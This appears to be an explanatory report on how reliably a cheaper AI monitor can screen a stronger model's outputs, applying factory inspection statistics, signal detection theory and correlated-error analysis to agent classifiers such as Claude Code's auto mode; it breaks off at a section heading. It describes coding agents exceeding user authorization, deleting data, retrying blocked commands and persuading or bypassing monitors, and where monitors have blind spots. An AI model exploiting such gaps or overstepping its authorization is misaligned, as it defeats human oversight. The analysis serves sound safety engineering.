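# How reliably a cheap monitor can inspect a more capable model's outputs

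## What it means for one model to inspect another

AI developers increasingly use one model to check another model's outputs. The checking model reads an answer, a piece of code or a proposed action, and either lets it through or stops it. It is usually cheaper to run than the model it checks, and often less capable. Factories have used a similar arrangement for about a century. Inspectors check a stream of items and sometimes make mistakes, so somebody has to decide how much to rely on their verdicts.

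In one case from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a user asks a coding agent, a language model that can run commands on a computer, to "clean up old branches", meaning outdated parallel versions of a software project. The agent lists the branches on the shared server, writes a pattern that matches the old ones, and proposes a command to delete them. But the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine, and deletion from the server is hard to reverse. Before the command runs, a second model must allow or block it in place of the user. It has to decide quickly because the agent can do nothing while it waits. This checker ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-sized model, even when the agent used a larger one.

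Leaving the decision to the user is unreliable, mostly because users stop reading the requests. They approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests are harmless, but a rate that high suggests that many people click by reflex. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) add in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents generate intermediate steps faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. A second strong model could keep up, but checking every interaction with a comparably capable model could double the cost of running the system, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper.

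### Four outcomes

In this report, the monitor is the model that checks another model's outputs, and a defect is an output that should be stopped. A defect may be a wrong answer, a patch that fails or a harmful action. Whether an output is a defect depends on what was required as well as on the output itself. For example, a command that deletes files from a server is a good output if the user meant the server copies, but a defect if the user meant the local ones.

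The monitor is right when it flags a defective output or passes a good one, and wrong when it passes a defective output or flags a good one. The table shows these four outcomes for an invented stream of 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are defective, with a monitor that passes 20% of the defective outputs and flags 5% of the good ones.

| | Monitor flags the output | Monitor passes the output |
|---|---|---|
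| **Output is defective** | Caught defect: 80 | Missed defect: 20 |
| **Output is good** | False alarm: 495 | Correct release: 9,405 |

Three quantities fix all four cells. The base rate, *p*, is the share of outputs that are defective before inspection, here 1%. The miss rate, *β*, is the share of defects that the monitor passes, here 20%; its complement, 1 − *β*, is the detection rate. The false-alarm rate, *α*, is the share of good outputs that the monitor flags, here 5%. (Statisticians call a false alarm a Type I error and a miss a Type II error.)

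The two error rates have different denominators. The miss rate is a share of the defects and the false-alarm rate is a share of the good outputs, so neither gives the chance that a particular flag is correct. In the example, the monitor raises 575 flags, and only 80 of them, about 14%, mark real defects. A single accuracy figure would be misleading here, because the monitor is right on 94.85% of the outputs, while one that passed every output unchecked would be right on 99%.

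Under full inspection, the monitor checks every output. Under sampled inspection, it checks a random sample, and the result determines what happens to the rest. Deployed systems often do neither. In Anthropic's design, file reads and edits inside the user's own project skip the classifier, because reads change nothing and the user can review and undo edits later. This may be a sensible way to reduce the monitor's work, but because a rule, not chance, selects the exempt actions, the monitor's findings on the remaining actions can't be used to estimate how many defects the exempt ones contain.

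### What makes a monitor cheap

The most obvious way to reduce a monitor's computation is to use a smaller model, which does less work for every token (a word or piece of a word) it reads or writes but is less competent in general. Kramár and colleagues gave three sizes of Gemini the same instructions for spotting requests for help with cyberattacks, and the smallest did worse than their best probes, which are detectors, described below, that use far less computation.

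A developer can also keep the same model and cut its reasoning. In the first stage of Anthropic's checker, the classifier outputs a single token, yes or no, without reasoning first. Only if that answer is "block" does the same model check again, reasoning step by step. This avoids most of the text generation, which is slow, and the second check can reuse nearly all the processing of the first prompt. Because the first stage doesn't reason and is instructed to err toward blocking, it will stop many harmless commands, which the second stage is meant to release. This arrangement, in which a check that uses little compute runs on every case and one that uses more runs only on selected cases, is called a cascade.

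A monitor may also see less context than the model it inspects. Anthropic's classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but neither the agent's explanations nor the results that its tools return. The shorter text makes the classifier cheaper to run, but Anthropic's main reason was to keep the agent from talking the classifier into a bad decision and to keep hostile text in web pages and files away from it. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier was worse at catching overreaching actions when it saw the fuller transcript. Its miss rate was lowest when it saw only the commands, but it then blocked things that the user had plainly asked for. Withholding text also causes a problem that tuning cannot fix. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the job in a tool result or invented it.

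The cheapest option is a probe. As a language model processes text it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token. A probe is a small classifier that somebody has trained to read those numbers. In its simplest form it multiplies the activations at each token by a set of learned weights and averages the results over the text:

score = (1/*n*) Σ *w* · *x*ⱼ

Here *x*ⱼ is the list of activations at token *j*, *w* the list of weights and *n* the number of tokens. If the score passes a threshold, the probe flags the text. Since the strong model has to compute its activations anyway, the only added computation is multiplying them by the weights. Kramár and colleagues report that this takes over 10,000 times less computation than having a language model do the same job. They tested probes on users' requests and left probes trained on a model's outputs to future work. They also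 found that probes trained on short texts failed on long ones. A probe also needs access to the strong model's internals, which customers of a commercial model do not normally have.

A developer can cut a monitor's cost in several ways at once. Anthropic's checker combined a mid-sized model, a one-token first answer and a shortened transcript. A cheap monitor may therefore be weak for several reasons, and these need different fixes. More thinking time can help a monitor that answers too quickly, but it will not supply a fact that the developer removed from the transcript.

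### Three jobs for an inspector

People use inspection for at least three purposes, and the same error rates do different damage in each.

One is *screening*: the monitor judges every item, and each verdict decides what happens to that item alone. The delete command is a case of screening. The miss rate matters most because every miss releases a defect. In the example, 20 of the 9,425 released outputs are defective, an outgoing defect rate of about 0.2%. A false alarm blocks one output or causes one retry.

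Inspection can also mean *accepting or rejecting a batch*. The inspector checks *n* items from the batch and accepts it if at most *c* of them are flagged. Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, give a plan for batches of 1,000 in which the inspector checks 170 pieces and tolerates two defects. If the example's monitor does the inspecting, its 5% false-alarm rate means it will flag eight or nine of 170 good outputs on average, so a batch without a single defect has less than a 1% chance of acceptance. False alarms were a nuisance in screening, but they make this plan unusable. Misses have the opposite effect, making bad batches look better than they are.

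The last is *estimating a defect rate*, where nobody stops anything and the aim is to learn how often the strong model goes wrong. The raw figure is the apparent defect rate, the share of items that the inspector flags, rightly or wrongly:

apparent rate = *p*(1 − *β*) + (1 − *p*)*α*

In the example this comes to 5.75%, nearly six times the true rate. Anyone who knows both error rates exactly can solve the equation for *p* and recover the 1%. But if they believe the false-alarm rate is 4% when it is really 5%, the same calculation gives 2.3%. When defects are rare, a small mistake about the false-alarm rate can throw the estimate off by more than the true defect rate.

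Opposite errors in a monitor's verdicts can cancel out when the verdicts are used to estimate an overall rate, but not when they are used to screen individual outputs. *Between the Commits* (2026), a study of AI coding assistants, used AI verdicts on samples of the assistants' statements and found that 23.0% of Claude's responses and 21.6% of those from OpenAI's Codex contained at least one inaccuracy. Human checkers disagreed with 1.8% of the AI verdicts on checkable facts, but correcting those verdicts would not have changed the measured accuracy because the mistakes in the two directions balanced. If the same verdicts had been used to block statements, each mistake would have either blocked an accurate statement or let an inaccurate one through.

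Accepting batches and estimating rates are easy to confuse because both start from a sample. Dodge and Romig kept them separate. They used the number of defects in the sample to decide what the inspector should do with the batch, not to estimate the batch's quality.

### Where the theory comes from

Harold Dodge and Harry Romig worked on inspection for the Bell System, the American telephone company, which bought and made parts in very large numbers. They dated their first central idea, a fixed limit on the risk of accepting a bad batch, to 1924. Their second, a limit on the average share of defects left after inspection, followed in 1927. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929), they explained how to protect the buyer at the least inspection expense, and in 1941 they published tables so that factories could look up the method.

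All of this assumed an inspector who, in the words of the 1941 paper, "never overlooks a defect". Engineers already had reason to doubt this, since Joseph Juran, later one of the best-known writers on quality, had published a note titled *Inspectors' Errors in Quality Control* in 1935. The standard plans kept the assumption for decades, and a 1967 master's thesis, *An investigation of the effects of two types of inspector error*, still described it as the classical one.

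In 1973, Collins, Case and Bennett worked out how both kinds of error change the results of a sampling plan. Khan and Duffuaa (2002), in *Effect of Inspection Errors on the Performance of Inspection Plans*, restate their formulas and use the equation for the apparent defect rate given above. Genta, Galetto and Franceschini (2020), in *Inspection procedures in manufacturing processes*, credit Hurst, also in 1973, with the first model of a multi-stage production line that allowed for both errors. A Virginia doctoral dissertation, *Statistically and economically based attribute acceptance sampling models with inspection errors* (1974), examined the cost of using a plan designed for a perfect inspector when the real one makes errors. Despite this work, See, Drury and colleagues complain in *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* that engineers all too often still design inspection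 procedures as if people would carry them out with complete accuracy.

The theory applies naturally to AI outputs. Each output is an item that the monitor passes or fails, which is the kind of inspection Dodge and Romig assumed. They also required that inspection leave the item intact, and reading an output does. They described a batch as pieces from a common source, made under essentially the same conditions, and suggested an hour's or a day's output for continuous production. A day's traffic from one version of a model doing one kind of work fits that description, as does a single long session. If the developer switched to a new model partway through the day, the traffic before and after the switch would be two separate batches.

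A factory can hold a batch in the warehouse until inspectors have checked a sample, but an agent's commands take effect one by one, and rejecting the session afterwards does not restore a deleted branch. Batch decisions therefore suit outputs that can wait, such as a set of unmerged patches.

### Two places where the fit is doubtful

Dodge and Romig worked out the plans that needed the least inspection for what they called uniform product, in which the chance of a defect stays constant from piece to piece. An agent's outputs may not meet that condition, since a misreading of the user's request can spoil everything that follows from it. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a similar effect in models carrying out long series of simple steps, where errors already in a model's context led it to make more. Performance improved when the experimenters let the model see only its most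 recent turns. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarizes that work and adds that the effect went away when the models reasoned before answering.

Clustering matters less if the sample is truly random, because a random sample represents the batch however the defects are distributed within it. It does harm when someone checks a few whole sessions and treats the hundreds of outputs in them as independent evidence. The inspector's verdicts can cluster too. The statistician W. Edwards Deming warned in *Some Theory on the Influence of the Inspector and Environmental Conditions* (1972) that, without statistical supervision, an inspector's work shows a built-in similarity between the items inspected. Likewise, a monitor that misreads one kind of command will probably misread it every time.

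The other doubt, which seems more serious, is whether the monitor can understand what it inspects. Dodge and Romig give the example of a lamp that is dimmer than its specification requires. An inspector may miss the defect through carelessness, but can measure the light without understanding how lamps work. No instrument can determine whether an instruction to "clean up old branches" covers those on the server. Anthropic found that in most of its classifier's misses, the classifier had recognized the dangerous action but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. A weaker model may be unable to find a flaw in a long proof or a subtle fault in a patch, and having the same model look again is then unlikely to help.

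If so, the monitor's miss rate depends on which mistakes the strong model makes, whereas a gauge's is roughly fixed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the probability of a false acceptance as Pr(*W*) × Pr(*V* | *W*), the chance that the worker's output is wrong times the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong output. In this report's terms, this is *p* × *β*, with *β* measured on the worker's actual errors. A monitor from a different model family helps only if its errors differ from the worker's. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge's error rates can change with the material it reads, so a measurement made on one agent may not hold for the next. A stronger producer could even make the monitor look worse, if it stops making obvious mistakes but still makes obscure ones. There would be fewer defects in total, but the monitor would miss a larger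 share of them.

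## Theory: how far a fallible monitor that checks everything can lower the rate of bad outputs

Suppose that a monitor checks every output and that its two error rates stay constant. Two kinds of output get past it. Missed defects make up a share *pβ* of the whole stream, and the good outputs that it releases make up a share (1 − *p*)(1 − *α*). Khan and Duffuaa define outgoing quality as the number of defective items that leave inspection divided by the number that the inspector accepts, so

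outgoing defect rate = *pβ* / [*pβ* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *α*)]

When defects are rare and false alarms few, the denominator is close to 1 and the outgoing rate is close to *pβ*. A monitor that misses 17% of defects therefore cuts the defect rate to about a sixth, whether there are a thousand outputs or a billion. One pass can't do more than check every output, so to lower the rate further, a developer has to lower the base rate, improve the monitor or add a second check.

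### A worked example

If 1% of a coding agent's 10,000 actions are defective, a monitor with a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false-alarm rate catches 83 of the 100 defects and releases 17. Anthropic reported those two error rates for its Claude Code classifier. The monitor also blocks about 40 of the 9,900 good actions, so about 68% of its flags are correct. The defect rate among released actions is 0.172%, close to the 0.170% given by the approximation *pβ*, the original defect rate times the miss rate.

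Now suppose a better agent replaces the first and only 0.1% of its actions are defective. The monitor releases 1.7 defects on average instead of 17. It still raises about 40 false alarms, because the number of good actions has barely changed, but it makes only 8.3 correct flags. About 17% of the flags are now correct.

Even with an outgoing rate as low as 0.017%, the chance that at least one defect gets through in 10,000 actions is about 82% if the actions are independent. Each action has a chance of *pβ* = 0.00017 of being a defect that gets through, so the chance that none does is (1 − 0.00017)^10,000, or about 18%. The chance of at least one escape is more relevant than the outgoing rate for a team that mainly fears one irreversible act, such as the deletion of a production database.

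Solving the formula for *β* gives the miss rate that a target requires. If *q* is the outgoing defect rate that the developer wants,

*β* = *q*(1 − *p*)(1 − *α*) / [*p*(1 − *q*)] ≈ *q*/*p*

With a base rate of 1%, a target of one defect per 10,000 released actions requires a miss rate of about 1%, one seventeenth of the example monitor's. A 95% chance that no defect escapes in 10,000 actions requires a lower miss rate, about 0.5%, even if the base rate is only 0.1%.

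The formula holds only if a flag removes the defect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, in which several models work on a task together. Something flagged a deviation in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the faulty state. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it. These runs show that a flag doesn't guarantee a repair, but they can't show how often flags work, because the sample leaves out runs that succeeded after a repair.

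A monitor that blocks a command before it runs comes closer to the formula's assumption, but the agent may still try again. In Anthropic's design, the refusal goes back to the agent with an instruction to find a safer path, and three refusals in a row stop the session. If the monitor missed each dangerous command with an independent probability of 17%, an agent that kept proposing equally dangerous commands would have a 43% chance of getting one through within three tries, which is why a limit on retries matters. The true figure could be well below 43% for an agent that proposes nearly the same command each time, because the monitor's verdicts are then unlikely to be independent.

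### When most outputs are wrong

The shortcut *pβ* is too low when defects are common. The exact effect is easier to see in odds, the number of defects per good output. The monitor lets through a share *β* of the defects and 1 − *α* of the good outputs, so it multiplies the odds by *β*/(1 − *α*), which is 0.171 in the example. If half of all outputs are defective, the odds fall from 1 to 0.171, and the outgoing defect rate is 14.6%. The shortcut gives 8.5% because it divides the missed defects by all outputs, including those the monitor removed.

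Hard problems produce streams like this, because most of a model's attempts at them are wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on training models to reason mathematically, derives the share of wrong answers among those that a verifier passes and shows that it grows as right answers become rarer. If a verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, about 5% of the answers it accepts are wrong when half of the attempts are right, but about 83% are wrong when only one attempt in a hundred is right. The researchers also had human experts recheck answers that their verifier had passed, and found more false acceptances on problems that had needed more attempts.

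Letting the strong model retry until the verifier accepts an answer does not remove this ceiling on accuracy. If each attempt is an independent draw with the same chance of being wrong, the answer that finally gets through is as likely to be wrong as any other accepted answer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) states that with unlimited resampling, accuracy converges to the share of accepted answers that are correct, which is 1 minus the outgoing defect rate. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that with few attempts a system behaves almost as if its verifier never accepted a wrong answer, because there have been few wrong answers to accept. The ceiling appears as the number of attempts grows.

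More attempts can even do harm. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) models a process in which each further attempt is less likely to produce a right answer and more likely to produce a wrong one that passes the check. With parameters from a set of programming problems, the expected value peaked after very few attempts. When the penalty for a wrong answer was ten times the benefit of a right one, the best number of attempts was zero for almost all the language models.

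### How much a flag proves

In the worked example, flags became less trustworthy as the agent improved, though the monitor had not changed. This happened because the odds of a defect among flagged outputs are the odds before inspection times (1 − *β*)/*α*, which is about 207 for the example monitor. A flag is therefore strong evidence of a defect, but at a base rate of 0.1% the odds before inspection are only 1 to 999.

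People who judge a flag by the monitor's accuracy alone commit the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked out the consequences for software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. He imagined a small installation with a million log records a day and two attempted intrusions, each affecting ten records, so that only one record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. Even if the software detected every intrusion record, it would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. The detection rate matters far less here than the false-alarm rate, since detecting only 70% of intrusion records at the same false-alarm rate would lower the share of real alarms only to 58%.

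Axelsson believed that a security officer who met mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore all alarms, even if there were few enough to investigate. If he was right, a monitor's detection rate overstates its protection wherever a person has to act on the flag. Blocking flagged outputs automatically avoids this problem, but false alarms then burden the agent and its user. The example monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.08%, a fifth of its present rate, for half of its flags to be correct at a base rate of 0.1%.

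When the monitor passes an action, it is almost always right, but mainly because defects are rare. In the example with a base rate of 0.1%, more than 99.98% of the released actions are good, compared with 99.9% of all actions before inspection.

### Misses against false alarms

A developer can usually lower the miss rate by setting the monitor to flag outputs on weaker evidence, but this also produces more false alarms. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions from noisy evidence, separates this choice of threshold from the monitor's ability to distinguish defective outputs from good ones.

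In the standard version, the monitor gives every output a suspicion score and flags those above a threshold, *t*. The scores of good outputs follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of defects follow a curve of the same shape with a higher mean, and the distance between the two means is *d′* ("d-prime"), the monitor's discriminating power. If Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*,

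*α* = 1 − Φ(*t*)  and  *β* = Φ(*t* − *d′*)

Together the two equations give *d′* = Φ⁻¹(1 − *α*) + Φ⁻¹(1 − *β*), so the two error rates determine *d′*. The example monitor has a *d′* of about 3.6. In the table, *d′* stays at that value and only the threshold changes, again for 10,000 actions with a base rate of 1%.

| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Defects released | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
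|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 5% | 2.5% | 2 or 3 | 495 | 16% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 10% | 10 | 99 | 48% |
| 2.65 | 0.4% | 17% | 17 | 40 | 68% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 30% | 30 | 10 | 88% |

The earlier target of one defect per 10,000 released actions required a miss rate of about 1%. This monitor could reach that rate by lowering its threshold, but it would then flag about 10% of good actions, raising 990 false alarms for 99 caught defects. To reach it while keeping the false-alarm rate at 0.4%, the monitor would need a *d′* of about 5.

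The theory also helps explain what the second stage of Anthropic's classifier contributes. The quick first stage had a false-alarm rate of 8.5% and a miss rate of 6.6%, for a *d′* of about 2.9. If Anthropic had only raised that stage's threshold until false alarms fell to 0.4%, the theory predicts that misses would have risen to about 41%. The full pipeline missed 17%, so the second stage's step-by-step reasoning seems to have improved discrimination as well as made the classifier more lenient. The estimate is rough, because Anthropic measured misses on only 52 real dangerous actions and nobody knows whether the scores follow bell curves. The curves' shape matters most in the tails, where a monitor with few false alarms has its threshold.

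If *d′* is zero, the two curves coincide and the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The monitor then does no better than blocking outputs at random. For example, if it flags 30% of defects and 30% of good outputs, the remaining outputs contain the same share of defects as before. When 1 − *β* = *α*, the formula gives an outgoing rate of *p*. A detection rate of 90% is therefore meaningless without the false-alarm rate. Engineers usually plot one rate against the other for every threshold as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which lies along the diagonal for a useless monitor.

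So far we have held both error rates constant as the base rate changed, but human inspectors' error rates may change with it. *Signal detection for human error correction in quality control* (1995) rates inspectors from 0 to 1 on what it calls lability. An inspector at 0 has fixed error rates, while one at 1 adjusts the threshold for flagging an item to costs, rewards and probabilities as signal detection theory prescribes. When defects are rare, a suspicious-looking item is usually good, so an ideal inspector needs more evidence to flag it. If they considered misses and false alarms equally bad, they would set the threshold at *d′*/2 + ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*]/*d′*. With a *d′* of 3.6, they would miss about 30% of defects at a base rate of 1%, and about 54% at 0.1%.

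A classifier that has a fixed prompt and judges each session separately is probably near 0 on this scale, because it has little information about how common defects are in other sessions. Its developer may be near 1. A developer who raises the threshold as the agent improves, because users complain that most blocks are mistaken, will also raise the miss rate.

### Outputs that never reach the monitor

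A monitor can catch only what it sees. If a share *κ* of the defects reaches it, then

overall detection rate = *κ*(1 − *β*)

and, for rare defects, the outgoing rate is about *p*[1 − *κ*(1 − *β*)]. If 90% of the defects reach the example monitor, it catches about 75% of them overall and releases 25 per 10,000 actions instead of 17. Even a perfect monitor would release 10. What counts is the share of defects that reach the monitor, which may be very different from the share of outputs. Exempting most of an agent's actions costs almost nothing if the exempt ones are harmless.

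Anthropic exempts file reads and edits within the project for roughly those reasons. Users can add rules that always allow certain commands, but the system drops rules broad enough to let the agent run any code, because the most dangerous commands would otherwise bypass the classifier. Anthropic concedes that any list of these broad rules will be incomplete.

An outside test suggests that coverage can matter a great deal. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an experiment with 128 scenarios that varied, among other things, how many objects a request covered and how risky the environment was. Claude Opus, with human verification, judged 253 of the agent's actions and found that 142 went beyond what the user had authorized. The system blocked 27 of those 142, an overall miss rate of 81%. The miss rate was 70.3% among those that reached the classifier. These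 figures imply that 91 of the 142 reached it, so *κ* was about 64%, and 51 unauthorized actions ran without the classifier checking them.

If the classifier had checked every action and missed the additional ones at the same rate, the overall miss rate would therefore have fallen only from 81% to about 70%. The main problem was the classifier's verdicts on these scenarios. More than half of the actions were unauthorized, which is very unlike ordinary traffic, and besthub.dev notes that the result does not contradict Anthropic's 17%.

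### Adding a second checker

A developer can combine two checkers by letting either one block an output, or by blocking it only if both agree.

Under the *either-blocks* rule, a defect escapes only if both checkers miss it. If their errors are independent, the combined miss rate is *β*₁*β*₂ and the combined false-alarm rate is 1 − (1 − *α*₁)(1 − *α*₂), or nearly *α*₁ + *α*₂. Two independent monitors with the example's error rates would miss 2.9% of defects and raise about 79 false alarms instead of 40.

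Under the *must-confirm* rule, the second checker reviews the actions the first has flagged and can release them. The false-alarm rates multiply to 0.0016%, or less than one false alarm in 9,900 good actions. But the detection rates also multiply, to 69% (0.83 × 0.83), so the pair would release 31 defects, almost twice as many as one monitor alone.

Medical testing often follows the must-confirm rule. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, a paper on tests for neglected tropical diseases, describes a cascade in which everyone takes a sensitive first test and those who test positive take a more specific second test. In its example, the first test detects 95% of infections and the second 80%, so together they detect 76%, fewer than either would alone.

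Anthropic's two stages follow the same rule. The second stage cleared about 95% of the first stage's false alarms but also let through about 11% of the dangerous actions the first had caught. No improvement to the second stage could bring the pipeline's miss rate below the first stage's 6.6%, because the second stage checks only what the first one flags.

Must-confirm can still miss fewer defects than either-blocks if the developer adjusts both monitors' thresholds. Suppose two independent monitors each have a *d′* of 3.6, and the combined false-alarm rate has to stay at 0.4%. Under either-blocks, each monitor has to flag less, and together they miss about 5.4% of defects. Under must-confirm, each can flag far more, and together they miss about 3.7%. One monitor alone would miss 17%, so most of the improvement comes from adding a second independent monitor, and much less from the choice of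 rule. Anthropic's instruction that the first stage should err toward blocking makes sense because monitors can flag more freely under must-confirm.

*The Two-Inspector Problem* (1986) had earlier reached much the same conclusion. It modelled two human inspectors as signal detectors and searched for the best incentives for each under various ways of combining the two inspectors. Two inspectors performed better than one, but the method of combination changed the system's performance by only 5% to 10%. The paper also describes a "fault rate effect", in which each successive round of reinspection detects a smaller share of the defects. Inspectors who adjust their thresholds as signal detection theory prescribes would produce this effect, because the first round removes most of the defects and the second inspector therefore works at a lower base rate.

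### When both checkers miss the same defects

All of these gains depend on independent errors. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* notes that medical researchers commonly assume independence because it simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers rarely report how their tests' errors are related.

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, examined the assumption for breast-cancer screening, where a program marks suspicious features on an X-ray and a human reader looks for them as well. Even if neither influences the other, the chance that both overlook a cancer is the product of their miss rates plus a covariance. The covariance is positive if the cancers that are hard for the program tend also to be hard for the reader. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*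 notes that one can write the same quantity with a correlation, *ρ*, between the two verdicts on true cases. For two monitors this gives

P(both miss) = *β*₁*β*₂ + *ρ*√[*β*₁(1 − *β*₁)*β*₂(1 − *β*₂)]

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of defects. If the correlation *ρ* between their misses is 0, 1% of defects get past both. If *ρ* is 0.3, which is modest by most standards, 3.7% do. At *ρ* = 1 they miss the same defects, so when either monitor can block an output, the second adds only false alarms. For two monitors with the running example's miss rate of 17%, a correlation of 0.3 raises the combined miss rate from 2.9% to 7.1%.

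The correlation can also be negative. *Aggregating multiple test results* gives the example of two tests for the coronavirus, one for the virus and one for antibodies. Antibodies can take weeks to appear, and by then the virus may have gone, so each test tends to work when the other fails. When both monitors are good, the correlation can be only slightly negative. Two monitors that each miss 10% of defects cannot have a correlation below about −0.11, the value at which they never miss the same defect.

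Shared misses lower the combined detection rate under the either-blocks rule but raise it under must-confirm. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease of sheep, gives formulas that show the increase, with the covariance added to the product of the two detection rates. If two monitors each miss a tenth of the defects, a must-confirm system misses the fewest when both miss the same tenth. Shared false alarms, however, hurt must-confirm. Stryhn, Lind and colleagues (2000) point out both effects in *Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases*. In the running example, a correlation of 0.3 between false alarms would leave about 12 false alarms per 9,900 good actions under must-confirm, compared with fewer than one if they were independent.

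### Why a second look by the same monitor disappoints

The cheapest second checker is the first one again. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, proved that repeating a check removes fewer faults than independence would predict, unless every fault is equally hard to find. Let *θ* be the chance that the monitor misses a particular defect. It varies from defect to defect, and its average is the miss rate *β*. Even if the two passes are independent for each individual defect, the chance of missing it twice is *θ*², and the average of *θ*² over all defects is

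P(both passes miss) = *β*² + Var(*θ*)

The variance cannot be negative, and it is zero only if *θ* never varies. Intuitively, a defect that has survived one pass is probably one of the harder ones, so the next pass is more likely than usual to miss it too. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* treats repeated calls to an AI verifier the same way, giving each candidate answer its own propensity to pass.

Littlewood and colleagues illustrated the result with data from an experiment on railway signalling software. To find eight planted faults in each of two programs, 27 students read the code and 36 tested it. In the second program, the readers missed 44% of the faults on average. If misses were independent, two readings would leave 19% of the faults, but because some faults were harder to find than others, they would leave 25%. Two rounds of testing would leave 33%. One reading and one round of testing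 would leave only 18%, less than if misses were independent, because the two methods had different weaknesses. For example, 15% of the readers and 94% of the testers missed one fault, while 78% of the readers and 28% of the testers missed another.

In the first program, the two methods' weaknesses overlapped slightly, but using each method once (20% left) still beat two readings (24%) or two rounds of testing (28%). Littlewood and colleagues proved that using each once is always better when two different methods would do equally well if each were used twice. If one method is much better than the other, using the better one twice may be the right choice. For AI monitors, this means that adding a weak model from another family is not necessarily better than running a strong one again.

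### Defects that neither checker can see

The extreme case is a defect with *θ* = 1, which the monitor misses every time. Suppose that a share *h* of defects is invisible to both checkers and that each independently misses a share *m* of the rest. After *k* checks, the share still undetected is

*h* + (1 − *h*)*m*ᵏ

The second term shrinks toward zero as the checks multiply, and *h* stays. It is a floor that no number of repeats can lower.

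*Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2017) connects such hidden groups to correlation between checkers. If defects fall into two groups, the covariance between two checkers depends on the product of the differences in their detection rates between the groups. When both checkers have a lower detection rate on the same group, the product is positive, and their errors look correlated to anyone who cannot tell the groups apart.

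The correlation of 0.3 from the earlier example could arise if both monitors always missed the same 3.2% of defects and independently missed 7% of the rest. Each would then miss 10% overall, and the two together would miss 3.7%. Adding a third such monitor would lower the figure to 3.3%, whereas three fully independent monitors would together miss 0.1%. Even a hundred monitors with the shared blind spot would miss 3.2%. With a base rate of 1%, about three defects in every 10,000 actions would therefore get through however many of these monitors the developer ran.

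But a correlation of 0.3 can also arise without a floor. Suppose instead that a fifth of the defects are hard, and each monitor independently misses about 43% of those and just under 2% of the rest. Each monitor again misses 10% of all defects, and the pair again misses 3.7%. But a third monitor now lowers that figure to 1.6%, and ten monitors would miss almost nothing. A developer who has measured only how often two monitors fail together can't tell which case applies, and so doesn't know how much a third would help.

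In agent monitoring, some defects are probably invisible because the developer has withheld information. If the transcript doesn't record where a command came from, every monitor that reads that transcript lacks this information. Other defects are invisible because the actions skip the monitor altogether, and a second monitor with the same exemption would miss them too. Lowering the threshold for flagging outputs may not help either, because a defect that looks exactly like a good output gets the same suspicion score.

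A second checker that catches different defects can lower the floor even if it is worse on average. Strigini and colleagues argue that a program for reading X-rays could be very useful if it was especially good at the cancers readers find hardest, even if it did much less well on most others. The earlier monitor always misses one group of defects, 3.2% of the total, and misses 7% of the rest. Suppose it is paired, under either-blocks, with a checker that misses only 10% of that group but 30% of everything else. The second checker misses about 29% of defects overall, nearly three times as many as the first. Yet if their errors are independent within each group, the two together miss about 2.4% of defects, compared with 3.7% for the pair with the shared blind spot.

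## Theory: what a sample can show when the inspector makes mistakes

So far the monitor has checked every output. Checking only a random sample from each batch saves work, but whether that is worthwhile depends on costs, which the next section covers. Sampling also adds a second source of error to the monitor's own mistakes, because the sample may not resemble the batch.

### Acceptance plans

An acceptance plan (*n*, *c*) is the batch rule used earlier: accept if the monitor flags at most *c* of *n* randomly chosen outputs. If the monitor never errs, the number of flags is the number of defects in the sample, and a batch with defect rate *p* passes with probability

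P(accept) = Σ C(*n*, *x*) *p*ˣ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ˣ, for *x* from 0 to *c*

Here C(*n*, *x*) is the number of ways to choose *x* outputs from *n*. The formula treats the draws as independent, which is close enough when the sample is a small part of the batch.

A graph of this probability against the batch's true defect rate is the plan's operating characteristic curve. It starts at 1 for a batch without defects and falls toward 0 as the defect rate rises. The ideal curve drops straight from 1 to 0 at the highest defect rate the developer will tolerate, but only a perfect check of the whole batch achieves that. According to the textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans*, the customary compromise is a 5% risk of rejecting a batch at the agreed acceptable rate and a 10% risk of accepting one at a rate the buyer wants to reject. The closer together these two rates are, the larger the sample has to be.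 In one of the chapter's examples, with a looser 20% limit on the second risk and batches of 500, it takes 51 checks to tell 5% defective from 15%, and 226 to tell 5% from 8%.

### Putting the apparent rate in place of the true one

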